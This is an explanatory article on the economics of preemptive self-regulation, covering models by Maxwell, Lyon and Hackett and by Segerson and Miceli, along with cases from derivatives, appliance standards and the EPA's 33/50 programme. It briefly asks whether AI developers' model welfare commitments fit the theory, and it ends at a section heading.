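# Preemptive self-regulation: when firms adopt voluntary standards to avoid binding rules, and whether AI model welfare commitments fit the theory

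## What preemptive self-regulation is

Preemptive self-regulation, or strategic preemption, is when a firm or industry restrains its own conduct to make a mandate or a campaign against it less likely or milder. A mandate is a binding rule that a legislature or regulator imposes. Self-regulation in general is any restraint that firms place on themselves without a legal duty to do so. *Preempting future regulations* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) gives examples that include the founding of financial exchanges, the licensing of professionals, safety standards and limits on advertising.

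Economists first modelled the idea for prices. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they showed that a regulated firm may cut its price a little to avoid a review that would cut it further. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, extended the reasoning to pollution and, by implication, to almost any conduct the public dislikes. They introduced it with quotations about real industries, two of which are useful to compare because the cases they describe ended differently.

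One example comes from household appliances. In a study of the industry published in 1975, Herbert Phillips, technical director of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." On energy use, at least, the manufacturers did not move faster. According to the US Energy Department's *History of Federal Appliance Standards*, several states were already adopting their own efficiency standards in the 1970s, and by 1986 manufacturers had concluded that uniform federal standards were better than varied state ones. Congress passed such standards in 1987. In *Testimony of Joseph M. McGuire* (2016), the association's president counted more than 30 federal standards, including revisions, on the ten product types the association covered.

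The other case is from Wall Street. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share index or an interest rate, and in 1994 and 1995 they produced a series of very large losses. *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that Congress require federal safety-and-soundness regulation of every major dealer in privately traded derivatives. Ten months later, six securities firms that together handled more than 90% of the business announced rules for themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995), each firm would report its 20 largest deals to federal regulators every quarter, identify the customers by code number, estimate its maximum losses with a computer model, and let an independent auditor check its compliance. The reporters had no doubt that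 the firms hoped to forestall Congress. No law followed, and GAO eventually closed its recommendation as not implemented, commenting that the six firms' voluntary action "has replaced the urgency for congressional action."

### Who is involved, and what they want

Firms want to avoid the cost of obeying or fighting a mandate. They would also rather choose their own method of compliance than have an agency choose it. A firm may welcome a rule that it expects to hurt its competitors more than itself, but this cannot arise in the simplest models, where all firms are alike.

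Consumers, or citizens more broadly, have mixed interests. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, they buy the product and also suffer from the pollution, so they want it both cheap and clean, and they want abatement only up to a point. Activists are the part of the public that has already organised. They can press for a law or pressure the firm directly through campaigns and boycotts, which economists call private politics.

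Regulators and legislators also have their own aims. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission when the six firms made their announcement, said he had resisted seeking a law, partly because he would not have known what to ask for. His agency helped to draft the voluntary rules. Thomas Lyon wrote for the Cato Institute (2003) that agencies often like voluntary programmes because they bring modest progress where the agency has no power to compel it, and because they keep its staff employed.

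### The economic theory of regulation

Models of preemption grew out of work that treats regulation as something people compete for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They seek subsidies, barriers to new entrants, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices. This is puzzling in a democracy, because the people who pay for these favours far outnumber those who receive them.

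Stigler's answer was that a policy that slightly harms a large group often survives because the group's members have too little to gain from learning about it. His leading example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figure cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people. Few would spend an evening studying oil policy to save $25, particularly when one vote is unlikely to change the result and a vote for a candidate also covers many other issues. Each refiner, however, had a great deal at stake. The retrospective by ProMarket (2021) traces part of this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who had explained why small groups find it easier to act together than large ones.

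Stigler looked for the pattern in occupational licensing, which protects those already in the trade. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, presumably because the farmers could organise to resist. Stigler said that the licensing results as a whole were not robust, so this example illustrates the pattern more than it proves it.

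Sam Peltzman developed the theory in 1976. In the version that Maxwell and colleagues take from Stigler and Peltzman, people who want a mandate face an organising cost, because they must first learn how the problem affects them, find out which remedies would work, and agree on a strategy. This cost grows faster than the group does, because each member of a larger group has a smaller stake and is more tempted to leave the work to others. Firms are few and know their own costs, so the model sets their organising cost at zero. Peltzman's later view of regulation was less sweeping than Stigler's. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted that health or safety rules may do good on balance, but pointed out that large established firms can afford them far more easily than small ones.

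*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models what happens once both sides have organised, without assuming that the industry wins. Each group spends resources on pressure, and policy settles where the opposing pressures balance. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much effect additional pressure has, how many people each group contains, and how much waste the policy causes. This contest over the shape of a mandate is the influence game. The players' efforts are usually called "lobbying", though the term also covers campaign contributions, political advertising and jobs for former officials.

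Becker's theory has been tested less than its fame would suggest. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando examined pressure for and against additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but Ando found no support for the idea that they also respond to their opponents' pressure. The study covers only one policy area and has limited data, but it gives a reason not to take for granted the assumption in models of preemption that each side adjusts to the other.

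Maxwell and colleagues used the cost of organising to explain how industries avoid unwanted regulation, as Stigler had used it to explain how industries obtain regulation they want. Citizens bear this cost when they campaign for a law, so a voluntary standard somewhat weaker than the law they would have won may be enough to keep them from starting. Lyon's Cato Institute article described such restraint as a way of shifting the starting point of the usual contest between interest groups.

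### Four things it resembles

Firms often adopt voluntary restraints for reasons unrelated to heading off a law. If they are acting to preempt one, they should restrain themselves more where the political threat is greater, at least up to a point, after accounting for differences in customer demand and the cost of restraint. Other explanations predict different patterns.

Some restraint attracts customers. A firm can recover the cost of making a product cleanly if buyers will pay extra for it, but they must be able to tell it from a rival's. Preemption has no such requirement. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, all firms sell an identical good and none can charge a premium for cleanliness, but they still reduce pollution. A higher price or a larger market share for the firm that restrains itself would therefore be a sign that its restraint attracts customers. Reports that go only to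 a regulator will not produce either. The derivatives dealers are a mixed case. Most of what they promised was information for federal agencies, but they also offered clients better disclosure of risks, which clients had reason to value after the previous year's losses.

Other voluntary restraint saves money. In the best-known examples, 3M saved about $500 million from 1975 onwards by preventing pollution, and Dow Chemical, working with an environmental group at its plant in Midland, Michigan, cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. Yet when the same group approached 65 other firms, none agreed to a similar project. In the Cato Institute article, Lyon took this as a sign that cost savings explain only a modest part of what firms do, though the firms might also have been wary of letting an environmental group into their plants. Maxwell and colleagues repeat a more telling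 example from the business literature. A large chemical company earned 55% on environmental projects that its employees had suggested but lost 16% on all its environmental projects taken together, so it had reasons other than savings for the rest.

The test for separating preemption from ordinary investment is whether a measure would earn the firm's normal rate of return without any political benefit. If it would, the firm should adopt it even where nobody is threatening a law. Whether the firm keeps the measure after a threat has passed is less informative, because equipment bought for political reasons stays in place too. A firm that regards a mandate as certain may also comply early, but only to save money by doing the work on its own schedule, since it doesn't expect to prevent the mandate.

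Lobbying against a bill has the same purpose as strategic preemption but does not change what the firm does. If the bill failed, strategic preemption would leave behind new equipment, an audit, a contract, or some other change that is hard to undo, while pure lobbying would leave nothing. The difficulty of undoing the change also matters to the theory, since in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, restraint that firms can freely reverse has no strategic effect.

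In practice, firms lobby against binding rules while adopting voluntary standards. American Banker's *Trade group favors voluntary oversight* describes the securities industry's trade association attacking the derivatives proposals in Congress as ill-conceived while it worked with the six dealers and the Securities and Exchange Commission on voluntary rules. The model predicts something similar. Firms that have already restrained themselves find each further step more expensive, so they fight harder against a mandate to go further, while the public fights less hard because it already has part of what it wanted. Lobbying therefore doesn't show that a firm is insincere about its voluntary standard or has given up on preemption.

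Strategic preemption and the legal doctrine of preemption have only the word in common. In American law, a federal statute preempts state law when it overrides it. For example, once a federal appliance standard exists for a product, a state may not keep a different one unless it obtains an exemption. Legal preemption is easy to recognise because one law displaces another, whereas firms use strategic preemption to prevent a law or weaken it. An industry may well seek legal preemption by asking for a mandate, as McGuire's association did when it declared its strong support for "a system of federal standards and state preemption."

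The confusion is likely in current debate about artificial intelligence, where the legal sense dominates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026. The dispute over whether the federal government may set aside state AI laws continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

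### Motive and effect

Evidence that a firm restrained itself to prevent a law does not show that the restraint worked. Phillips stated this motive plainly, but appliance makers still ended up with dozens of mandates.

There is some evidence of both the derivatives dealers' intent and the effect of their commitments. The Los Angeles Times report bears on their intent, and GAO's closing comment on the effect is unusually direct for the office that had asked for the law. The sponsor of H.R. 20, a 1995 derivatives bill, likewise told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that industry and regulators had carried out the bill's major provisions on their own after it failed to pass. But GAO also mentioned the absence of any major market catastrophe, and the chief regulator had never wanted a law, so Congress might not have acted even without the six firms' commitments.

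A firm that adopts a voluntary standard out of conscience may also prevent a law. People deciding whether to campaign for one look at how much of the problem remains, and the standard may leave them as little to campaign for as if the firm had adopted it to avoid regulation.

A model welfare commitment is an AI developer's public promise to protect interests that its models may have, in case they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may have a preemptive motive for making one. Their income depends on running these models, so they could lose a great deal under a law that protected the models' interests, and a modest early promise might weaken demand for such a law. But a commitment's effect on regulation can differ from the motive behind it. Legislators could cite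 a promise as a reason not to regulate even if the developer made it purely out of concern for its models, and a promise meant to forestall a law could mainly draw attention to the question.

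## How much voluntary restraint deters a mandate

If a modest promise can weaken demand for a law, a firm will want to know how little it can promise. Maxwell and colleagues worked this out for pollution and found that it depends mostly on how much money and effort supporters of a law would need to fight for it, though a stronger threat of legislation does not always bring more restraint.

### A game in three stages

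In the first stage of the model, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution control, if any, to install voluntarily. Their choice must be binding. For example, a firm could build the control into its production equipment, sell an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest, or advertise its cleanliness so heavily that backing out would ruin its image.

In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter the influence game. If they stay out, there is no mandate. If they enter, they pay the organising cost and lobby for stricter control, while the firms lobby against it. Each side's spending moves the mandate in its direction, but each additional dollar achieves less than the last because policymakers have limited time for any one issue. A mandate can add to what firms have volunteered but cannot reduce it.

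In the third stage, firms make and sell their product under whatever controls apply. Each firm chooses its output given what the others produce, and total output determines the price. Abatement, or reducing pollution, raises the cost of producing each unit and requires costly equipment, so profits fall as abatement rises, and each further increase reduces them by more.

Firms can work backwards from the last stage to the first. Let V be the abatement they volunteer and Z the total after a political fight, including whatever the mandate adds. A consumer gets a benefit U from abatement, spends m on lobbying and bears a share f of the organising cost. Consumers stay out of politics if

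U(V) ≥ U(Z) − m − f

The left side contains no political costs because consumers get voluntary abatement without lobbying for it. A unit of voluntary abatement is therefore worth more to consumers than a unit they have to lobby for, so firms can satisfy them with less. Firms then compare their profit at V with their profit if they volunteered nothing, paid for lobbyists and ended up under a mandate.

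The model resembles older models of how established companies keep newcomers out of a market, but here the newcomers are consumers deciding whether to enter politics. In the older models, a newcomer who stays out gets a fixed payoff, so the established company has to make entry less attractive. In this model, firms use voluntary restraint to make staying out more attractive. Their restraint also improves what consumers could get by entering, but preemption can still succeed because the value of staying out rises faster.

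### Why restraint changes the fight

After firms restrain themselves, they oppose a mandate more strongly (they become "tough", in the terms of industrial economics) and consumers push less hard for one (they become "soft").

If a fight over the mandate takes place anyway, the firms' voluntary abatement makes the mandate weaker than it would have been. But under a condition that Maxwell and colleagues state in a lemma, the mandate shrinks by less than the firms have volunteered, so firms that fail to prevent the fight end up with more total abatement than if they had done nothing.

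The condition is necessary because, in the model, more lobbying by firms provokes more lobbying by consumers, which could in principle outweigh the softening. The lemma rules that out by requiring that one side's spending have little effect on how much the other side's next dollar achieves. Becker, whose theory of pressure groups supplies the second stage, saw no general reason to expect such an effect to go one way or the other. Ando's study of endangered species listings found no sign that groups respond to their opponents' pressure. This slightly eases the concern, but it fits poorly with a model in which each side reacts to the other.

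### Three ranges of political cost

Proposition 1 of the paper describes what an industry will do at different levels of organising cost, assuming that its firms can coordinate.

When consumers' organising cost is in a middle range, the industry volunteers some abatement and consumers stay out of politics. Firms offer less abatement as that cost rises, because consumers who find it harder to organise will settle for less. Above this range, consumers would not campaign even if firms did nothing, so firms do nothing. Below it, consumers can organise so easily that deterring them would cost firms more than fighting them, so firms volunteer nothing and fight.

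The lowest range of organising costs, in which preemption is unprofitable, may not exist. Lobbying costs money even for consumers who are already organised, and if it costs enough, firms profit from preempting even when organising costs nothing. This tends to happen when consumers value further abatement highly, or when abatement quickly becomes so expensive that firms will resist it strongly, because consumers would then have to spend heavily to win. Maxwell and colleagues report that it is easy to construct numerical examples with or without this range. They also show that firms acting separately can preempt only over a narrower range of organising costs, because each is tempted to leave the restraint to the others.

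Invented numbers can illustrate these ranges. Suppose consumers value an amount Z of abatement at 10Z − Z²/2, and a political fight would lead to a law requiring Z = 6. Consumers would value that abatement at 60 − 18 = 42, leaving them a net gain of 30 if organising and lobbying cost them 12. Firms can match this gain by volunteering an amount V for which 10V − V²/2 = 30, which is about 3.7. Consumers accept little more than 60% of the abatement the law would have brought because they avoid the cost of the fight. If the fight cost them 42, they would gain nothing from it and would be blockaded.

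This version ignores how voluntary abatement affects the result of the fight. Suppose instead that each unit firms volunteer reduces the mandate by only half a unit, so that a fight produces total abatement of 6 + V/2. Consumers then have more to gain from fighting after firms have restrained themselves, so firms must volunteer more to deter them.

| Consumers' political cost | V needed if the fight always gives 6 | V needed if the fight gives 6 + V/2 |
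|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 36 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 |

The required amount would be higher still if the example let consumers' lobbying costs fall as they became softer.

The lowest range can occur only in the right-hand column. When a fight always results in 6 units of abatement, firms never need to volunteer more than 6, so preemption is always cheaper than losing. In the right-hand column, they may need to volunteer more than the law would have required. Suppose V units of abatement cost the industry V², and a fight would cost it 10 in lobbying plus 36 to comply with the mandate. The industry will then volunteer at most about 6.8 units, which cost 46. If the political cost to consumers is 12, preemption costs the industry about 24, so it volunteers. If the political cost is 4, preemption would cost 51, so the industry fights. Voluntary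 abatement drops from 6.8 units to zero when the political cost falls below about 5.

Because of this drop, an observer cannot infer the strength of the opposition from a lack of voluntary restraint. Opponents may be too weak for firms to worry about, or too strong to appease with voluntary standards.

### Who gains when firms preempt a law

Firms preempt regulation only when doing so raises their profits. Maxwell and colleagues claim in Proposition 4 that consumers gain too, compared with a world in which firms volunteered nothing and consumers fought for a law. They therefore describe self-regulation, where it occurs, as a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off once the costs of political influence are included.

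Under the lemma's condition, consumers who fight are better off if firms have already restrained themselves, because they end up with more abatement and spend less on lobbying. Firms that preempt leave consumers just indifferent between accepting the restraint and fighting for more. Accepting the restraint is therefore also better for consumers than fighting when firms have done nothing.

In the example above, consumers' gain from preemption depends on the first step. When the fight always gives 6, preemption leaves consumers with the same 30 they would have had anyway, and the firms keep all the saving. When restraint improves the result of the fight, firms must volunteer 4.9 units at a political cost of 12, and consumers get about 36.8. Consumers get less abatement than the law would have given them, but they come out ahead because they have not paid for a campaign.

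Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution limits, because coordination allows them to preempt regulation in cases where they otherwise could not. They also conclude that governments should be careful about paying for consumers to take part in regulation, as some US states do through offices that represent electricity customers. Such help is useful when consumers are blockaded, but too much of it can reduce their net benefit. In the example, lowering consumers' political cost from 12 to 6 would raise their net benefit from 36.8 to about 43.7. Lowering it further to 4 would make firms give up on preemption, and consumers would net only 38 after a political fight.

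Preemption can benefit both firms and consumers while leaving pollution far from its best level. Under Proposition 3, political fights produce too little abatement even without preemption, partly because consumers are more numerous than firms and so rely more on one another to do the lobbying. Preemption can move abatement further from the ideal, and when consumers are almost blockaded from lobbying, firms need to do almost nothing to prevent a law. According to Resources' *Green Corporate Social Responsibility*, self-regulation that preempts a law typically raises welfare, but the result depends on the politics, because officials who really pursued the public interest would leave companies little room to improve on the law.

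The result also relies on several premises that often fail in practice. One is that firms can't abandon their voluntary restraint later. Consumers in the model have only one chance to lobby, so if firms could drop the restraint afterwards, consumers would have given up the law for nothing. In reality, consumers can return to the legislature, and fear of a new campaign may keep firms to their word. But then someone has to keep monitoring firms and stay ready to organise, which is part of the cost that preemption was supposed to save.

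The model also assumes that a unit of abatement costs firms the same whether they volunteer it or a law requires it. Maxwell and colleagues point out that self-regulation is even more attractive if it is cheaper, which it may be when firms can choose their own methods. But firms sometimes find a mandate more convenient, as American appliance makers did when they came to prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state ones. An industry in that position has less reason to prevent a mandate.

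The premise about information is harder to defend. Consumers in the model see how much firms have done and know what a fight for a mandate would bring. But learning these things is part of the cost of organising, so people who have not organised are poorly placed to judge whether an offer is good enough. They may accept too little, particularly when their information comes from the firms. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, cite evidence from Kim and Lyon that companies reported their greenhouse gas reductions to the US government selectively, and that the reported reductions may have been only greenwash. Proposition 4 does not show that consumers are protected if they misjudge what they are accepting.

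Finally, the consumers in the model are identical, and nobody else suffers from the pollution. Maxwell and colleagues decided that adding other groups would teach them little, since each would side with either the firms or the environmentalists. That may be true of groups that lobby, but a group that stays out of politics can lose from preemption. Suppose a town downwind of the factories values abatement as much as the consumers do and takes no part in politics. A law would give it a benefit of 42 at no cost. Preemption at a political cost of 12 gives it only 36.8, and the town saves nothing in return because it would not have paid for the campaign.

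When those harmed cannot organise at all, their organising cost is in effect infinite, so they are blockaded and firms have no preemptive reason to do anything for them. Future generations and animals are in this position, and AI models would be too if they are moral patients. Other people may campaign on their behalf, which gives firms a reason for restraint, but the firms only need to satisfy the campaigners. How much the firms do will depend on what the campaigners care about, how well they can tell whether a measure helps, and what a campaign would cost them. Proposition 4 could still hold for the firms and the campaigners whether those harmed gain a great deal, a little or nothing.

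### Toxic chemicals in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested one prediction of the model, that firms pollute less where the threat of regulation is greater. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record that Congress created in 1986. Manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their releases of several hundred chemicals to it every year. The first figures, for 1987, became public in June 1989.

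The inventory should itself have increased the threat, because it made it much easier for citizens to find out who was polluting. Some stock market evidence fits this. Research cited in the paper found that companies reporting releases lost market value on the day the first figures came out, and that those with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. These companies may also have been responding to embarrassed shareholders or customers.

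The test covered 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead, mercury and chloroform, in US states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40% over the period. To compare states with different amounts of industry, Maxwell and colleagues divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of members per thousand residents in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, combined. A state with many members has people who care about pollution and an organisation already in place, so a campaign should be easier to start.

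Comparing membership directly with pollution could mislead, because pollution may affect who joins such groups or where environmentalists live. The paper therefore used a two-stage estimate, which first predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education, population and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. It then estimated how releases varied with predicted membership, allowing for income, population, land and water area, and a general trend over time.

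States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of shipments, as the model implies. The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level but modest. Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average, and the typical state had only about two members per thousand. The estimated trend common to all states lowered the release rate by about 9% of the average each year. Differences in membership therefore explain some of the variation between states but very little of the 40% national fall.

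A nationwide increase in the political threat might explain the shared trend, and Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the inventory caused such an increase. They could not test this directly because nobody had collected the data before 1987. They did find that states with high release rates in 1987 made the largest cuts, which is consistent with disclosure having weakened the blockade where people had found it hard to organise. The exception was Montana, where the release rate did not fall. They concluded that its citizens were still blockaded, noting that a copper company had dominated the state's politics for decades. But Montana alone is weak evidence, and some convergence would have occurred without any political threat because dirty plants can usually reduce their releases cheaply.

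The method is also open to doubt, because education and voting habits may affect pollution other than through membership of environmental groups, for instance through the age of a state's factories or how strictly its officials enforce existing rules. If so, the two-stage estimate of the effect of threatened regulation includes some of these other effects.

The larger problem is that a mandate was already coming. Maxwell and colleagues describe the 17 chemicals as unregulated, but Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that two of them damage the ozone layer and were due to be phased out by 1996 under the Montreal Protocol. Congress had also listed the chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, and firms could expect binding standards for them from 2000. Some of the reductions after 1990 may have been early compliance with rules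 that firms no longer hoped to prevent. Bui found that public disclosure may have contributed to the decline in petroleum refineries' reported releases but was not its only cause.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies that refused or missed the targets faced no penalty. About 1,300 of the roughly 10,000 companies invited to join this 33/50 programme did so, and the agency announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early. Maxwell and colleagues thought the programme might have signalled a threat of federal regulation, since releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while those of other chemicals in the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory fell by 22%. The two ozone-depleting chemicals among the 17 account for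 part of this gap.

The most supportive follow-up is *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), which studied about 320 manufacturing companies and reused some of the original study's data on states. Companies with plants in states with more Sierra Club members per head were more likely to join the programme. They also polluted less. Membership that was 10% higher was associated with releases about 3% lower, compared with about 1% in the original study. The link with pollution is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, which counts against the idea that companies joined to attract green customers.

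Innes and Sam also found that joining the programme reduced a company's releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with most of the effect in the first year. Their main explanation for why companies joined was the prospect of lighter enforcement, which the model of preemption leaves out. Companies with more past inspections and enforcement actions were more likely to join, and after joining they received fewer of both. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections by between 26% and 37%, depending on the estimate, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%, although the EPA had said that joining would make no difference to enforcement. If companies joined for this reason, they were seeking a benefit under existing law, which they could get whether or not anyone was campaigning for a new one.

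Other studies disagree about whether joining reduced pollution at all. Vidovic and Khanna compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Only 126 had made commitments of their own, and these cut their releases by 46%, against 43% for the rest. After adjusting for other differences, two of the three main estimates showed no effect of a plant's commitment, while the third showed a reduction. Local regulatory pressure did not predict which plants would commit. Comparing only plants whose parent companies had joined could hide a real effect, since those companies might have ordered reductions at all their plants. But a check on 8,583 plants, which included plants of companies that had not joined, also found no effect.

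*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) came to the opposite conclusion. Plants that took part reduced their releases significantly faster than plants that did not, though the effect looked weaker in company-level data. Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft attributes the difference to how earlier researchers counted participants. Companies that had joined owned 5,832 plants in the sample, but only 1,033 of those plants took part, so earlier researchers had counted thousands of plants that had promised nothing. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and, according to Bi and Khanna, found reductions in some industries and for some kinds of release but not others.

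Even conclusive evidence that the programme achieved nothing would not refute the model. A law against toxic releases would apply to every company that emits them, so a serious threat of such a law should make companies cut back whether or not they have joined a voluntary scheme. Comparing participants with other companies measures the effect of joining, but not the effect of a threat that both groups faced. The evidence on Sierra Club membership is more relevant to the model, but it is weaker than the large falls in pollution would suggest.

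### A threat to one industry

Metal finishing, the plating and coating of metal parts, makes it easier to separate the effect of the threat from that of the voluntary programme. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on waste water from metal-working plants, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones. Between the two proposals, it launched a voluntary programme for metal finishers with targets for 2002. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) followed 199 plants, 65 of which joined the programme.

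Joining the programme made little or no difference to a plant's air emissions over the whole period, although participants did reduce theirs by more than other plants in the later years, when the threatened rule was stricter. The threat itself appeared to affect both groups throughout. Plants that reduced the share of their emissions from chemicals covered by the proposed rule made larger overall cuts, which Brouhle and colleagues interpreted as a response to the threat.

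But their measure is partly circular. A plant that cuts the covered chemicals for any reason will lower both its total emissions and the share those chemicals make up. The result shows that the reductions were concentrated in the chemicals under threat, as preemption predicts, but the same pattern would appear if these chemicals had been the cheapest to cut.

Their evidence on which plants joined bears on people who find it hard to organise. Plants were more likely to join in states where environmental groups raised more money, and less likely to join if more of the people living nearby belonged to ethnic minorities. If minority communities have less political influence, the model would predict this uneven pattern, although the share of minority residents did not predict how much plants reduced their emissions.

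When the EPA issued the final rule in 2003, it exempted metal finishers. The agency said it did so because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops, the small plants that do finishing work for other firms. The exemption therefore may not be a success for preemption.

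## Voluntary agreements made under threat of a law

Governments often bargain with firms over restraint, whereas in the discussion so far firms chose it alone and the public could only accept it or fight for a law. In a voluntary agreement, a firm or industry meets a target while the government refrains from imposing a mandate. The European Commission, for example, negotiated agreements with the European, Japanese and Korean car makers' associations to cut carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. When a regulator can bargain, the amount of restraint depends on what each side expects to happen if the talks fail.

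### How the two sides settle on a target

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator who wants the best result for society negotiates with one firm. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a mandate with probability p. Lecture slides based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, give a simple version in which each unit of abatement costs the same. The firm accepts an agreement if

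c_V × a_V ≤ p × c_M × a_M

Here a_V and a_M are the abatement levels under the agreement and the mandate, and c_V and c_M are the corresponding costs per unit. The left side is the firm's cost under the agreement, and the right side is its expected cost if it refuses. The model assumes that c_V is lower than c_M because an agreement lets the firm choose its own methods. Similarly, the regulator requires the agreement to bring society at least p times the net benefit of the mandate.

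The slides include a problem that illustrates this, although their printed answers are wrong. Abatement of a units benefits society by 100a − a²/2. Each unit costs 20 under a mandate and 10 under an agreement, and the chance of a mandate is 50%. The best mandate requires 80 units, which would cost the firm 1,600 and bring society a net benefit of 3,200. The firm therefore expects to pay 800 if it refuses to agree, so it will accept up to 80 units at the lower cost. The regulator expects a net benefit of 1,600 without an agreement, and 20 voluntary units would provide the same benefit. Both sides prefer any target between 20 and 80 units to leaving the outcome to the legislature, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power.

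Much of this range comes from the cost saving. If voluntary abatement also cost 20 per unit, the firm would accept no more than 40 units and the regulator no fewer than about 23. A deal would still be possible because the first units of abatement are worth the most, so society gains more from a guaranteed moderate amount than from an even chance of 80 units or none.

| Probability of a mandate | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts |
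|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 16 |
| 25% | 9 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 33 | 120 |

At the lower cost, the ideal amount of abatement is 90 units. A regulator with all the bargaining power could get the firm to agree to this level once the chance of a mandate reached about 56%, and would not ask for more. A weak regulator would get far less even if a mandate were almost certain. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), reached the same conclusions in general terms. With a single firm, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, a stronger threat generally raises the target, and the ideal level is possible but not guaranteed. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

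The firm must also believe that the government will keep its side of the deal. If a new legislature can impose the mandate anyway, the firm gains little from the agreement. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas, 2002) examines this problem in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France.

### Programmes that follow a failed law

Some voluntary schemes exist because the government has no credible threat left. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes, including one based on the energy content of fuels. Business groups formed an alliance of about 1,400 lobbies against the proposal and won one exemption after another. Facing defeat in the Senate, the White House withdrew it. Its October climate plan relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. An environmental campaigner complained that the plan had no "hammers or sticks" in case the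 voluntary measures failed. The country missed the plan's target of returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2000.

Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, use this history to argue that such programmes are often weak substitutes for laws that cannot pass. They interviewed current and former EPA officials. None said that a threat of regulation was important in creating the programmes, and all said that the agency typically used them where it had no legal authority to act. Companies joined for modest benefits. Johnson & Johnson, for instance, received technical advice, free software and a database of electric motors and their suppliers. By most accounts, even the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals began when large polluters asked the agency to formally recognise cuts they were already making.

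In their model, the regulator can pay a fixed cost to propose a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. If the tax fails to pass, the regulator can offer a subsidy to firms that adopt a clean technology. The subsidy represents the advice and publicity that real programmes provide. It is weaker than the tax for two reasons. The regulator keeps it below the value of the damage each firm would avoid, because public money is costly to raise and much of it goes to firms that would have joined for less. Unlike the tax, the subsidy also cannot lead firms to close when their pollution does more harm than their profits are worth.

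The industry may restrain itself to prevent the tax, but it has no reason to prevent a subsidised voluntary programme. A government that gives up on the tax and plans such a programme from the start therefore removes the industry's motive to act on its own. Lyon and Maxwell point out that this can leave society worse off even when the programme is slightly better than the tax, because the threat of the tax might have led to self-restraint that was better than either.

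### Inferring the threat from the agreement

The two models differ in what an agreement implies about the strength of the threat behind it. In Segerson and Miceli's model, even a slight chance of a law is enough to produce some agreement, so an agreement alone is weak evidence of a strong threat. An ambitious target is better evidence, because a firm would not accept it unless it expected a costly law. A modest target is ambiguous, since the 20 units in the example above could result from a 50% chance of a mandate and a regulator with no bargaining power, or from a 12.5% chance and a regulator with all of it.

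In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a public voluntary programme is a sign of a weak threat, because the regulator offers one only after a tax has failed or when a tax is not worth proposing. Based on their model, an observer can check whether the scheme came before or after the defeat of a bill, and whether firms joined to avoid a cost or to receive a benefit.

Climate policy provides examples of both patterns. The American programmes followed the collapse of the energy tax. But Böhringer and Rutherford report that in several rich countries, campaigns for voluntary agreements led governments to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. Industry made its offers while those plans were still under consideration, which fits a bargain under threat. The taxes might not have passed, though, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that governments can use voluntary agreements where other measures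 face strong political opposition.

### When a firm restrains itself before the talks

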